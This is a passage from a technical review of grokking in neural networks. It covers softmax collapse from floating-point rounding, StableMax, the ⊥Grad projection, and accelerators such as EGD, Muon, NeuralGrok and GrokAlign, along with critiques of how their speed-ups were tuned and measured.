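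Prieto and colleagues calculated a gap of 15.9 from the full spacing between adjacent float32 numbers, but float32 rounds to the nearest number, so the limit is slightly higher. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives it as 16.6 for float32, 36.7 for float64 and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format. With several wrong answers, the limit applies to the sum of their exponentials. For addition modulo 113, the gap would have to reach about 21.4 in float32 if all 112 wrong answers had equal outputs.

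Barron and colleagues illustrate the error with outputs of (9, −9, −9), where the first answer is correct. Each wrong answer has an exponential of e⁻¹⁸, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, relative to the correct answer's 1. The three exponentials should sum to 1.00000003, but float32 rounds the sum to 1. The computed loss is then log 1 = 0, and the gradient for the correct output is 1 − 1 = 0 instead of −3 × 10⁻⁸. The gradients for the wrong outputs are still 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, because float32 stores small numbers accurately when they are not added to 1.

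Losing such a small gradient would hardly matter under plain SGD, because the step would be tiny anyway, but Adam can move the weights a long way even when the gradient is tiny. Prieto and colleagues found that collapse also stopped generalisation under SGD, but in that test they divided the learning rate by the gradient's length, which compensates for small gradients much as Adam does.

### Does collapse stop grokking?

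Prieto and colleagues trained the MLP at different numerical precisions and counted the training examples that had collapsed. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise without weight decay, then stopped rising as more examples collapsed. The rise stopped earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy, and the model did not grok even in float64.

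They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

This version, StableMax, divides each s(x) by the sum of all of them. For outputs of (9, −9, −9), the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer has a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02. Outputs of this form would have to reach about ±5,800 before the sum collapsed. With StableMax and no weight decay, the MLP grokked on all three datasets tested, including addition with 40% of the pairs.

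StableMax changes the loss everywhere, so this result alone does not show that rounding was the obstacle. Barron and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by rewriting cross-entropy so that small exponentials are not lost to rounding, which leaves the loss unchanged in exact arithmetic. They trained MLPs on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, and test accuracy reached about 61% by step 1,250 with both versions of the loss. At that point the standard version reached the float32 limit, the training loss spiked and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected version, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

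Rounding also harmed runs with weight decay. On addition modulo 31, a transformer with weight decay of 1 averaged 94.3% test accuracy with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected loss. With StableMax it averaged 97.3%, and the gaps between its outputs grew into the thousands. Barron and colleagues showed that under AdamW with weight decay, the output gap levels off near ln(1/ε), where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a gap of 18.4, just above the float32 limit, so weight decay does not always prevent collapse.

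However, collapse does not always end learning. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. The loss spiked repeatedly, and test accuracy rose a little with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Earlier researchers had called this pattern the slingshot effect. Computing only the loss in float64 removed the spikes, which shows that rounding caused them.

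The wrong-answer gradients that survive collapse explain the spikes. The gradients over all outputs normally sum to zero, but during collapse they do not, so each step shifts the average of the final layer's weight vectors away from the average of the features that feed into it. The features then drift in the opposite direction, and both averages grow exponentially. Eventually the output gap for some examples falls back below the limit and their missing gradient reappears. By then, the running average of past gradient sizes that Adam divides by has shrunk almost to zero, so its next step is about 50 times larger than the one before, and the predictions become almost random. Liu and colleagues also stopped the spikes by subtracting the mean from the output gradients, which makes them sum to zero again.

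Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on what else controls the weights. If the network normalises its features before the output layer and has no weight decay, a spike increases the norm of the weights and acts like a cut in the learning rate, which can help. In their own runs, which lacked this normalisation, the spikes were only harmful. Collapse can therefore stop grokking, slow it down, or accompany it through the spikes.

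Prieto and colleagues also tried to imitate collapse directly. At epoch 6,000, when a network was starting to generalise, they began multiplying its output for the correct answer by zero, and test accuracy stopped improving. This removes the correct answer's gradient, but it also changes the loss. For example, if the outputs are (9, −9, −9) and the first is the correct answer, setting it to zero makes the gradients for the wrong answers about 8,000 times larger. The imitation is weak evidence because those gradients stay tiny in real collapse.

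Avoiding collapse is not enough for grokking either. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Long before then, the updates would become too small to change a float32 weight. Prieto and colleagues observed this second kind of rounding error under SGD.

Higher precision only postpones collapse if the outputs keep growing. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained ResNet-18, an image network, and its outputs reached the limits of both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic within a million updates. They were investigating reports that networks trained far past overfitting become resistant to adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Earlier work had called this a form of grokking. With cross-entropy, the apparent resistance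 came largely from collapse, which removed the gradients used to construct the attack. When they rescaled the outputs to restore those gradients, the attack succeeded on nearly every image.

### The ⊥Grad update

⊥Grad targets the growth of the weights itself. With SGD as the base optimiser, the update is

w ← w − ηg⊥, where g⊥ is the part of g orthogonal to w

A small enough step −ηg⊥ lowers the loss unless g⊥ is zero. Since g = g∥ + g⊥ and the two parts are at right angles, g·g⊥ = ‖g⊥‖², so the step changes the loss by −η‖g⊥‖² to first order. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and gradient (−2, −1), the orthogonal component is (−0.8, 0.6), so the loss initially falls at a rate of 1 per unit of learning rate, compared with 5 for the full gradient.

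The proof does not cover Adam, which changes the direction of the step by dividing each coordinate by a different amount. Suppose the weights are (10, 1) and the gradient is (−1.9, −1.2), which has a cosine of about −0.9 with the weights. The component orthogonal to the weights is (0.1, −1). On its first step, Adam rescales this to (1, −1). This vector's dot product with the gradient is −0.7, so subtracting a small multiple of the vector from the weights raises the loss.

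Both versions worked well on the arithmetic tasks. Prieto and colleagues report that the transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 iterations of ⊥SGD. On addition, the MLP trained with ⊥AdamW reached 100% training and test accuracy at almost the same time. With AdamW, even at the best weight decay they found, the MLP generalised more slowly and still overfitted first. That comparison varied the weight decay but not the learning rate, and tuning the learning rate can considerably shorten the delay before generalisation.

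Outside these tasks, the effects were small and mixed. ⊥SGD raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7% on the image dataset CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 69.3% to 69.0% on ImageNet.

### Layers, rescaling and Adam

The published formula uses a single vector of all the weights as its reference direction. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) describes the implementation as instead removing the component of each layer's gradient that is parallel to that layer's weights, then rescaling the result to the length of the original gradient.

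Projecting each layer's gradient separately blocks more NLM than projecting the whole network's gradient at once. Suppose a homogeneous network has two layers, with weight vectors of length 1 and 3. Lengthening the first by 9% and shortening the second by 1% is orthogonal to the combined weight vector, because 0.09 × 1² − 0.01 × 3² = 0. It still scales the outputs by 1.09 × 0.99, an increase of about 8%. A whole-network projection allows this change, which a layer-by-layer projection would block.

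Both versions of ⊥Grad prevent only the output scaling that comes from longer weights. If two layers with weight vectors *a* and *b* together compute (a·b)x, turning *a* towards *b* still increases the output without lengthening either vector.

Rescaling the orthogonal component to the full gradient's length makes the remaining step larger. When the cosine between the gradient and the weights is 0.9, the orthogonal component has √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 of the gradient's length, so rescaling multiplies it by about 2.3. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is about 7. Under SGD, this amounts to a higher learning rate for every direction orthogonal to the weights.

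Adam produces a similar increase without the explicit stretching. The optimiser catalogue entry *⊥Grad (OrthoGrad)* places the projection before the base optimiser's step, so Adam's average of squared gradients no longer includes the parallel component. If both components are spread evenly over the weights, dividing by the smaller average enlarges the orthogonal step by the same factor of 2.3. ⊥AdamW can therefore learn faster than AdamW at the same nominal learning rate. The factor of 2.3 is only a guide, because the cosine of 0.9 comes from output layers late in ordinary training. In a network trained with ⊥Grad, the gradient may never align so strongly with the weights.

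Hedges compared the versions with and without stretching over ten seeds on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference. The result may not carry over to grokking, where the gradient can be much more closely aligned with the weights. Hedges also proves that, without stretching, the orthogonal component shrinks to zero, so only scaling the weights could lower the loss further. The proof does not quite show that the weights converge, because it bounds only the sum of the squared step lengths. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares but an infinite total length. With stretching, even a tiny orthogonal component produces a full-length step, and Hedges suspects that this often prevents convergence.

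⊥Grad also slows the growth of the weights. For plain SGD without weight decay, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖w − ηg⊥‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g⊥‖²

The weight norm still grows, but only by this second-order amount. A step of a given length rotates a short weight vector more than a long one, so limiting the norm's growth is another way to increase the effective learning rate.

### Does NLM cause the delay?

The strongest evidence that NLM causes the delay in generalisation comes from three runs on modular addition. Ordinary training without weight decay never generalised. Training with StableMax, which prevents collapse but still allows NLM, generalised after a delay, while training with ⊥AdamW, which suppresses NLM, generalised without one. Concluding from the last two runs that NLM causes the delay requires assuming that NLM slows useful learning and that ⊥Grad changes nothing else that matters.

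In a single SGD step, removing the parallel component leaves the orthogonal one unchanged, so any delay must build up over many steps, as larger outputs shrink the whole gradient. For example, if a three-layer homogeneous network's correct output exceeds its one close competitor by 5 and NLM doubles the outputs, the gap becomes 10 and the gradient for that example falls to roughly a ninetieth of its former size. Prieto and colleagues note in an appendix that NLM reduces the effective learning rate in this way, and that they did not explore the effect in their main experiments. If this is how NLM delays grokking, larger steps might shorten the delay even while NLM continues.

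Adam compensates for much of this shrinkage by keeping its steps near the learning rate η. Under Adam, the parallel component could instead slow learning by taking up part of each step. If so, ⊥AdamW helps by giving the orthogonal component a larger step, and the natural comparison would be an AdamW run with a higher learning rate.

The timing is another difficulty. NLM is supposed to take over after the network has fitted its training set, but under ⊥AdamW, training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together, so the intervention must have changed what the network learned before it finished fitting. Scaling can lower the total loss somewhat earlier, once most examples are correct, but the alignment that Prieto and colleagues measured arose mainly after overfitting. Switching on ⊥Grad only after overfitting would test their explanation more directly.

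Something other than NLM can also delay generalisation. Squared error penalises outputs for overshooting their target, so scaling up the outputs soon stops reducing the loss, yet several researchers have seen shallow networks grok under squared error without regularisation. Prieto and colleagues cite these results to explain why such networks don't need weight decay.

One such factor is how easily the network can memorise. In most runs, Prieto and colleagues gave each number its own input unit. When they instead represented each number by a random 14-bit string, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. They take this as evidence that easy overfitting triggers NLM. The result fits equally well with the simpler view that the delay is long when memorising is much faster than learning the rule.

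Chen, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics*, tested a related idea with an optimiser called AdamO. They argue that changes in the length of the weights contaminate Adam's averages and disturb the learning of direction. AdamO therefore updates length with an SGD-style step and direction with Adam, and projects the direction step again after Adam's division to keep it orthogonal to the weights. On addition modulo 97, AdamO passed 95% test accuracy at epoch 2,785, against 2,508 for AdamW, so separating the two updates did not speed up grokking. This result does not contradict the ⊥Grad experiments, because AdamO keeps the parallel update and all these runs used a weight decay of 1.

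Chen and colleagues attribute AdamO's slightly higher final accuracy to decay that acts only on the weight vector's length, in contrast to AdamW's "isotropic" decay. This distinction is doubtful, because AdamW's decay also multiplies the whole vector by a number just below 1, which shortens it without changing its direction. The two optimisers may still differ in how strongly they decay the weights.

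Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, gives a better idea of when the projection matters. Mai trained networks on 500 handwritten digits, 30% of them mislabelled. Adding ⊥Grad to Adam raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network from 52.2% to 69.0%, averaged over five seeds. Its training accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.2%, close to the 70% a network would score by fitting only the correct labels.

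In these runs the gradient had a clear component along the weights. With 48,000 training images, the gradient was already nearly orthogonal to the weights, so the projection removed little, and the final weights had a larger norm with ⊥Grad than without it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, both methods eventually memorised the errors. Mai suggests comparing ⊥Grad with early stopping, which would also limit memorisation and so might account for the gain on the digits.

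NLM remains a plausible cause of part of the delay under cross-entropy. The ⊥Grad experiments do not isolate its effect, because ⊥Grad also enlarges the useful part of each step, limits the weight norm and alters training before the network has fitted its data.

### Whether the weight norm must fall

An older explanation attributes grokking mainly to the weight norm. In this view, a network first fits the training set with large weights, and weight decay then slowly moves it towards a solution with smaller weights that generalises. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay, gradient descent after memorisation effectively minimises the norm among weights with zero training loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases, with the slow drift beginning after a time of about 1/λ, where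 λ is the weight decay strength.

Prieto and colleagues found that MLPs trained with StableMax and no weight decay grokked while their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking does not require the norm to fall. This does not contradict the theorems, which assume weight decay. The theorems' account also fits cross-entropy imperfectly, because in exact arithmetic that loss never reaches zero at finite weights.

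⊥SGD provides another counterexample. The equation above shows that without momentum or weight decay, the norm cannot fall at any step, whether or not the gradient is stretched. A network trained this way can only generalise with a constant or rising norm. But the 400-iteration result is not strictly an example of grokking, because ⊥Grad removed the delay.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report grokking with a rising norm. They trained a transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. A second network, the student, then learned the same operations modulo 107, partly by imitating the first network's output probabilities. It generalised from only 20% of the pairs, and without weight decay its norm rose throughout. The teacher may have supplied information the student could not have found alone. With 30% of the pairs but no teacher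 or weight decay, the same kind of network did not grok within 15,000 iterations, even with a StableMax loss.

Singh and colleagues go further and reject the idea that generalising solutions are more efficient, meaning that they reach the same loss with a smaller norm. A rising norm does not refute that idea, because the loss was falling at the same time. In a three-layer homogeneous network, doubling the weights multiplies the output gaps by eight. If the norm doubles during grokking while the gaps grow sixteenfold, the network has become twice as efficient. Testing the efficiency claim would require comparing either norms at equal loss or output gaps divided by the cube of the norm.

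## Equalising gradient directions and comparing accelerators

⊥Grad removes one part of the gradient, while Egalitarian Gradient Descent (EGD) and the optimiser Muon keep every part but make them equally strong. EGD is based on the idea that a network generalises late because the gradient is very weak in some of the directions it needs to learn. In published experiments, EGD, Muon and several other accelerators have shortened the delay before generalisation. Which one looks fastest depends heavily on how carefully the experimenters tuned the alternatives and whether they checked that the accuracy lasted.

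### Singular values of a gradient matrix

The weights of one layer form a matrix, with a row for each output neuron and a column for each input, so their gradient *G* is a matrix too. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern across the layer's inputs and each *u* a pattern across its outputs. They all have length 1, and the *v*s are at right angles to one another, as are the *u*s. The singular value *s* is the strength of the gradient in the direction given by its *u* and *v*.

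Suppose a 2 × 2 gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, with singular vectors u₁ = v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Its rows are then (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the weights by 0.1 in the first singular direction and by 0.001 in the second. Setting both singular values to 1 changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and SGD then moves the weights by 0.01 in each direction.

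Adam's first step, by contrast, turns every entry of the same gradient into 1. The resulting matrix is 2u₁v₁ᵀ, so the weak direction has disappeared.

Equalising the singular values also fixes the size of the step. A matrix with *r* singular values of 1 and the rest 0 has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of √r, however small the original gradient was. After a network has fitted its training set, its gradient shrinks, so SGD's steps shrink too, but equalised steps do not. A speed-up could therefore come from the larger steps rather than from the equal singular values.

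### Egalitarian Gradient Descent

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* replaces the gradient matrix with

G̃ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

which keeps every *u* and *v* and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. The argument for doing so comes from a linear classifier with two input features. The correct label depends only on the sign of the first feature. The second is irrelevant and has a tiny variance, ε. In the training data the first feature is never close to zero, so a classifier that wrongly gives some weight to the second can still label every training point correctly. The test points lie closer to the boundary, where that weight causes errors.

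Gradient descent multiplies the unwanted weight by 1 − ηε at each step. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the unwanted weight takes about 23,000 steps to shrink tenfold, whereas the useful weight settles within a few dozen. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηε) if the unwanted weight starts out large, but grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε if it starts out small. The proposed remedy multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The errors in both weights then shrink by a factor of 1 − η per step, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 steps.

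*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) also derives a delay from unequal speeds in a solvable model. The slow direction determines when the model generalises. By then the fast direction has almost finished changing, so predictions on the test examples become correct within a short interval, which shortens as the delay grows. Accuracy can then jump even though the weights change smoothly.

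These models show that unequal speeds can produce grokking, but the EGD proof concerns a different method from EGD. The gradient of a linear classifier with one output has a single row and thus a single singular value, so the EGD formula only divides the gradient by its length. A gradient of (10, 0.1) becomes about (1, 0.01), and the first component is still a hundred times larger than the second. In a real network, a small singular value may mark a useful direction that the network learns slowly, but it may also mark a direction the network has already learned or reflect noise in the batch.

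The main experiments applied EGD to the hidden layer of a small network with 512 hidden units, which learned from half of each addition table. They counted the epochs until test accuracy reached 95%:

| Modulus | SGD | EGD | Column normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 863 |
| 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 328 |
| 127 | 3,293 | 62 | 133 |

EGD needed 45 to 53 times fewer epochs than SGD, but the SVD made each epoch slower. At modulus 97, the time fell from 157 seconds to 11, a factor of 14. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.7 for these tasks and doesn't report a learning-rate search for SGD or the variation across seeds. At modulus 97, SGD took roughly 50,000 steps and EGD roughly 1,100, whereas the tuned SGD runs in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* took a median of 800 steps to reach 90%. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that poor tuning of the SGD baseline could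 explain much of the gap.

Column normalisation, a simplified version of EGD, divides each column of the gradient by its length. It does not generally equalise the singular values, and in the example above it leaves their ratio at exactly 100. Yet it sped up grokking 12 to 25 times, and at modulus 97 it took slightly less time than EGD. Much of EGD's gain may therefore come from keeping the steps large. Running SGD with its gradient rescaled to the same length as EGD's would separate the effect of step size from that of equalising the singular values.

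A version of EGD that needs less computation raises another doubt about the theory. It estimates only the strongest directions, and its pseudocode discards the rest of the gradient. On modular addition this slowed grokking, as the theory predicts. At modulus 97, keeping 64 directions took 237 epochs instead of 116. On sparse parity, where the network must learn whether the sum of a few chosen bits is odd, discarding weak directions often helped. With two relevant bits, keeping 40 directions took 42 epochs, against 109 for full EGD. With four relevant bits, keeping 30 directions also beat full EGD, but keeping 40 never reached 95%.

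EGD did less well against Grokfast on a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. Grokfast took 910 steps, full EGD 1,170 and the lower-compute version 980. Full EGD was also very unstable, although it changed only one layer. The Adam baseline took 55,780 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues reported 39,890 for nominally the same run, so a single baseline run is a poor basis for calculating an exact speed-up. Grokfast used its published settings, while the lower-compute EGD required choosing how many directions to keep.

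### Singular value and change over time

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* also presents EGD as a simplified version of Grokfast. It argues that EGD weakens directions with large singular values, which it labels "high-frequency", and that Grokfast favours low frequencies too. But EGD separates directions within a single gradient by their strength, while Grokfast separates components of the gradient by how quickly they change from step to step.

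If the example gradient stays the same at every step, Grokfast with λ = 2 triples both singular values, to 30 and 0.3. Their ratio is still 100, whereas EGD reduces it to 1. If instead the strong direction stays constant and the weak one changes sign at every step, Grokfast triples the strong direction and barely changes the weak one, so the ratio grows to about 294. EGD makes them equal, so it amplifies the fast oscillation relative to the constant direction, whereas Grokfast suppresses it.

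The methods would act alike if strong gradient directions usually fluctuated quickly and weak ones persisted. That may hold in some networks, but the paper does not measure it. The success of both methods is therefore not evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Muon's orthogonalised momentum

Muon equalises singular values too, but it works on the momentum instead of the current gradient. It also avoids the SVD. It first divides the momentum matrix by its length and then repeats a calculation called a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

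X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each Newton–Schulz iteration keeps the matrix's singular vectors and changes each singular value *s* to as + bs³ + cs⁵, usually with coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, normalisation first scales them to about 1 and 0.01. One iteration then changes them to 0.70 and 0.034, reducing their ratio from 100 to 20. After five iterations, both are about 0.70.

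The result is "orthogonal" in the sense that its rows or columns are nearly at right angles to one another. Unlike a ⊥Grad update, it need not be orthogonal to the weights. If the weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the example gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the weights, and its equalised version has 0.99. Here orthogonalisation makes the update more parallel to the weights, which is the opposite of what ⊥Grad does.

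In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, the drop from 153 to 103 epochs is an average over several arithmetic tasks, a parity task and three versions of softmax. The paper uses the same weight decay for AdamW and Muon but does not report learning rates or the number of seeds. It also omits results for each task, so readers can't tell whether Muon was faster on every task or much faster on a few. The reported p-value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ is inconsistent with the t-statistic of 5.02, which corresponds to a p-value of at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ for any number of runs. The difference between the optimizers would be significant at either p-value.

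In July 2026, Wang tested which part of Muon is responsible for its speedup. Muon orthogonalises each update and multiplies it by a fixed "spectral scaling" factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Wang switched these two operations on and off separately in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Over five seeds at a learning rate of 0.001, the average number of steps to first reach 95% accuracy was 1,856 for full Muon, 1,744 for orthogonalisation alone, 3,088 for scaling alone (standard deviation 1,107) and 2,372 for AdamW. Orthogonalisation alone took 26% fewer steps than AdamW (p = 0.010), while scaling alone was no faster.

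Wang repeated the comparison at three learning rates with four seeds each. At 0.0003, all four runs with orthogonalisation alone grokked, but only one with scaling alone did. At 0.001 and 0.003, orthogonalisation was again faster than scaling, though with p-values of 0.052 and 0.053. Muon first reached 95% significantly sooner than AdamW only at the lowest rate (p = 0.025), and it had no advantage at the highest.

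The ablation is good evidence against spectral scaling as the source of the speed-up. The contribution of orthogonalisation is less clear, because switching it off left the raw momentum, which shrinks as the gradient shrinks. The comparison therefore changed both the balance between directions and the size of the steps. The natural control would be to divide the momentum by its length and leave its singular values unequal. A related test suggests that full equalisation is not needed for speed. With one Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five, the network first reached 95% after 1,544 steps, sooner than with full Muon.

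Muon's advantage also depended on the task. On multiplication, Muon took 1,850 steps and AdamW took 2,250. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps to AdamW's 5,850, and one of Muon's five runs failed. Wang blames spectral scaling for the slower result, and removing it did reduce Muon's step count to 6,230. Wang then states that Muon without scaling beat AdamW on subtraction, but in the reported averages only the version with one iteration did so, at 5,040 steps.

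The optimisers also reached different solutions. At the grok step, the largest singular value of the weights was about 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. This is partly because each of Muon's orthogonalised steps, at a learning rate of 0.001, can change a matrix's largest singular value by only about 0.001. The number embeddings (the vectors representing the inputs) concentrated on a few frequencies with AdamW but stayed spread out with Muon.

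Wang argues that Muon did change the embeddings, because their relative change was about 1 under both optimisers. But an embedding that only shrinks almost to zero also has a relative change of about 1, so this measure does not show whether the embeddings were rewritten or nearly erased.

*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) reports much larger gains from adding curvature information to Muon. Its variant grokked addition after 290 steps at modulus 103, compared with 2,320 for Muon, and after 220 steps at modulus 107, compared with 4,520. The paper tuned each optimiser over two learning rates but used only one seed per modulus. Muon's step count nearly doubled between these two very similar tasks, so the eightfold and twentyfold speed-ups are rough estimates at best.

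### A learned gradient transformation

EGD and Muon use fixed rules, whereas *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, small network to change the gradient. This network gives each gradient entry a score, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplies each entry by its weight, so no entry changes sign. The method then rescales the result to a length of 1. In the published code, the small network takes only the value of each entry as input, so it can give more weight to large or small gradients but cannot target a particular layer.

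NeuralGrok trains this small network on a separate set of examples. Zhou and colleagues used half of each table for testing and set aside 2% of the other half for this purpose, which is about 94 pairs for modulus 97. Every four steps, the method takes a trial step with a copy of the main network, measures the loss on the set-aside pairs, and adjusts the small network to lower that loss. It does not use the test pairs, but the set-aside pairs give it a direct signal about generalisation that Grokfast and Muon lack.

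These are the steps each method needed to reach 95% test accuracy:

| Task | Standard | Grokfast-MA | Grokfast-EMA | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | none | 8,853 | none | 1,896 |

NeuralGrok was fastest on every task except subtraction. Grokfast's speedups were far below its headline figure of fifty-fold, and both versions of it were slower than standard training on addition. The standard runs in this comparison used a weight decay of 0.001 and took only 1,280 steps on multiplication.

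Zhou and colleagues also found that Grokfast-EMA was unstable and that Grokfast-MA was sensitive to its settings. With Grokfast-EMA, test accuracy repeatedly collapsed after reaching 100%. They used Grokfast's recommended filter settings without tuning them for each task. They tried weight decays of 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.001 for every method because standard training failed at 0.01. On the addition task, Grokfast-MA was faster at 0.01 than at 0.001, so the shared value put it at a disadvantage.

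Much of NeuralGrok's success on the hardest task may come from rescaling gradients to a constant length, which could also explain part of the benefit of EGD and Muon. Standard training did not succeed on that task within a million steps, but it did once Zhou and colleagues rescaled every gradient to length 1, without any learned weights. The learned weights were also specific to their task and helped little when transferred to subtraction.

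### GrokAlign's comparison and a simple norm penalty

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* gives the broadest comparison of accelerators and introduces its own method, GrokAlign. The method is based on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes. Any part of the Jacobian orthogonal to the current input has no effect on the output there, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient to remove it. GrokAlign removes that part by adding a penalty on the Jacobian's size to the loss, so it changes the gradient only indirectly.

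The comparison covered five tasks with ten seeds each. XOR here means classifying long, noisy vectors by the product of their first two entries. The figures are mean epochs to reach a threshold, with the number of successful runs wherever some failed:

| Task | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 of 10) | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 of 10) | 242 | 101 |
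| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 of 10) | none | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | none | 166 |

GrokAlign sped up every task, by factors of 1.5 to 20. ⊥Grad helped greatly on sparse parity but failed completely on two tasks, and Grokfast made no significant improvement on any task. The thresholds ranged from 80% on MNIST to 99% on addition. On XOR, the network also had to be robust to random input noise, and a penalty on the Jacobian directly encourages this robustness.

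The methods received very different amounts of tuning. The experimenters tried four settings for Grokfast on a single seed and then used α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 on every task. This is the same weak filter as in the original digit experiment, so it could hardly have had much effect. Even the largest λ they tried, 1, was below the values of 2 and 5 that Lee and colleagues used for arithmetic. For GrokAlign, they chose from several penalty strengths for each task, ending up with values from 0.01 to 1.

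⊥Grad has no setting of its own to tune, and it was run with the baseline's weight decay, which was 1 on addition. Prieto and colleagues had tested it without decay. The projection removes the part of the gradient that increases the weight norm, leaving little to oppose such strong decay, which may be why no run grokked. The study shows that GrokAlign works on a range of tasks, but leaves open whether it would beat a well-tuned Grokfast or ⊥Grad.

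*GrokAlign* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, calls Jacobian alignment "the cause for grokking". The speed-ups do not establish this, because a penalty can make a network generalise by a different, faster route than an ordinary network takes.

The weight penalty that vuciv switched on after overfitting is much simpler. It matched Grokfast on multiplication and, after a search over settings for both methods, was faster on addition (720 steps against 1,300) and subtraction (1,040 against 1,190). It also reached 95% accuracy on division in 980 steps, where Grokfast had failed. However, its accuracy was unstable after grokking, so the step counts overstate how well it worked.

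### First crossing and lasting generalisation

That instability matters because a grok step records only the first crossing. Wang therefore also reports the step after which accuracy stays at 95% or more for the rest of the run. In a comparison with eight seeds on addition modulo 97, the two measures rank the optimisers differently:

| Optimiser | First crossing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 |
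| Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Muon without scaling | 1,630 | 1,630 |
| Muon without scaling, one iteration | 1,395 | 3,800 |

The version with one Newton–Schulz iteration reached 95% accuracy first, 20% sooner than standard Muon (p = 0.005). But in six of the eight runs its accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23%, and it took more than twice as long as standard Muon to generalise for good. At a learning rate of 0.0003 it was faster and stable, so the reversal in ranking also depends on the learning rate.

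A high learning rate can make a run seem to grok much earlier than it did. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a run on Dyck sequences, which are strings of matched brackets, with only 50 training examples. Accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above that level for three consecutive evaluations until step 11,900, so measuring by the first crossing makes the run seem to grok about 13 times faster.

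Measures of lasting accuracy are also imperfect, because a longer run has more chances to relapse. They vary between sets of runs too. At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon takes 1,856 steps to reach lasting generalisation in Wang's main ablation but 4,744 in the learning-rate sweep, although the average first crossing is identical. Muon still beats AdamW in the sweep, but by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 2.4.

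Some procedures hide relapses. EGD switches off once validation accuracy passes a threshold, so accuracy after that point reflects the ordinary optimiser. Many runs in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) stop when both training and test accuracy exceed 99%. For its full-length runs, the paper records whether test accuracy later fell below the threshold and whether training accuracy fell with it, which distinguishes a loss of generalisation from a general breakdown in training.

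Leaving failed runs out of an average can distort it just as badly. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* counts each failed run at the full budget of 50,000 epochs. ⊥Grad's mean of 59 epochs on XOR can cover only the two runs that succeeded. Counting the other eight at their budget of 1,000 epochs, by the same rule, raises the mean to 812. This turns an apparent 2.5-fold speed-up over the baseline's 148 epochs into a 5.5-fold slowdown.

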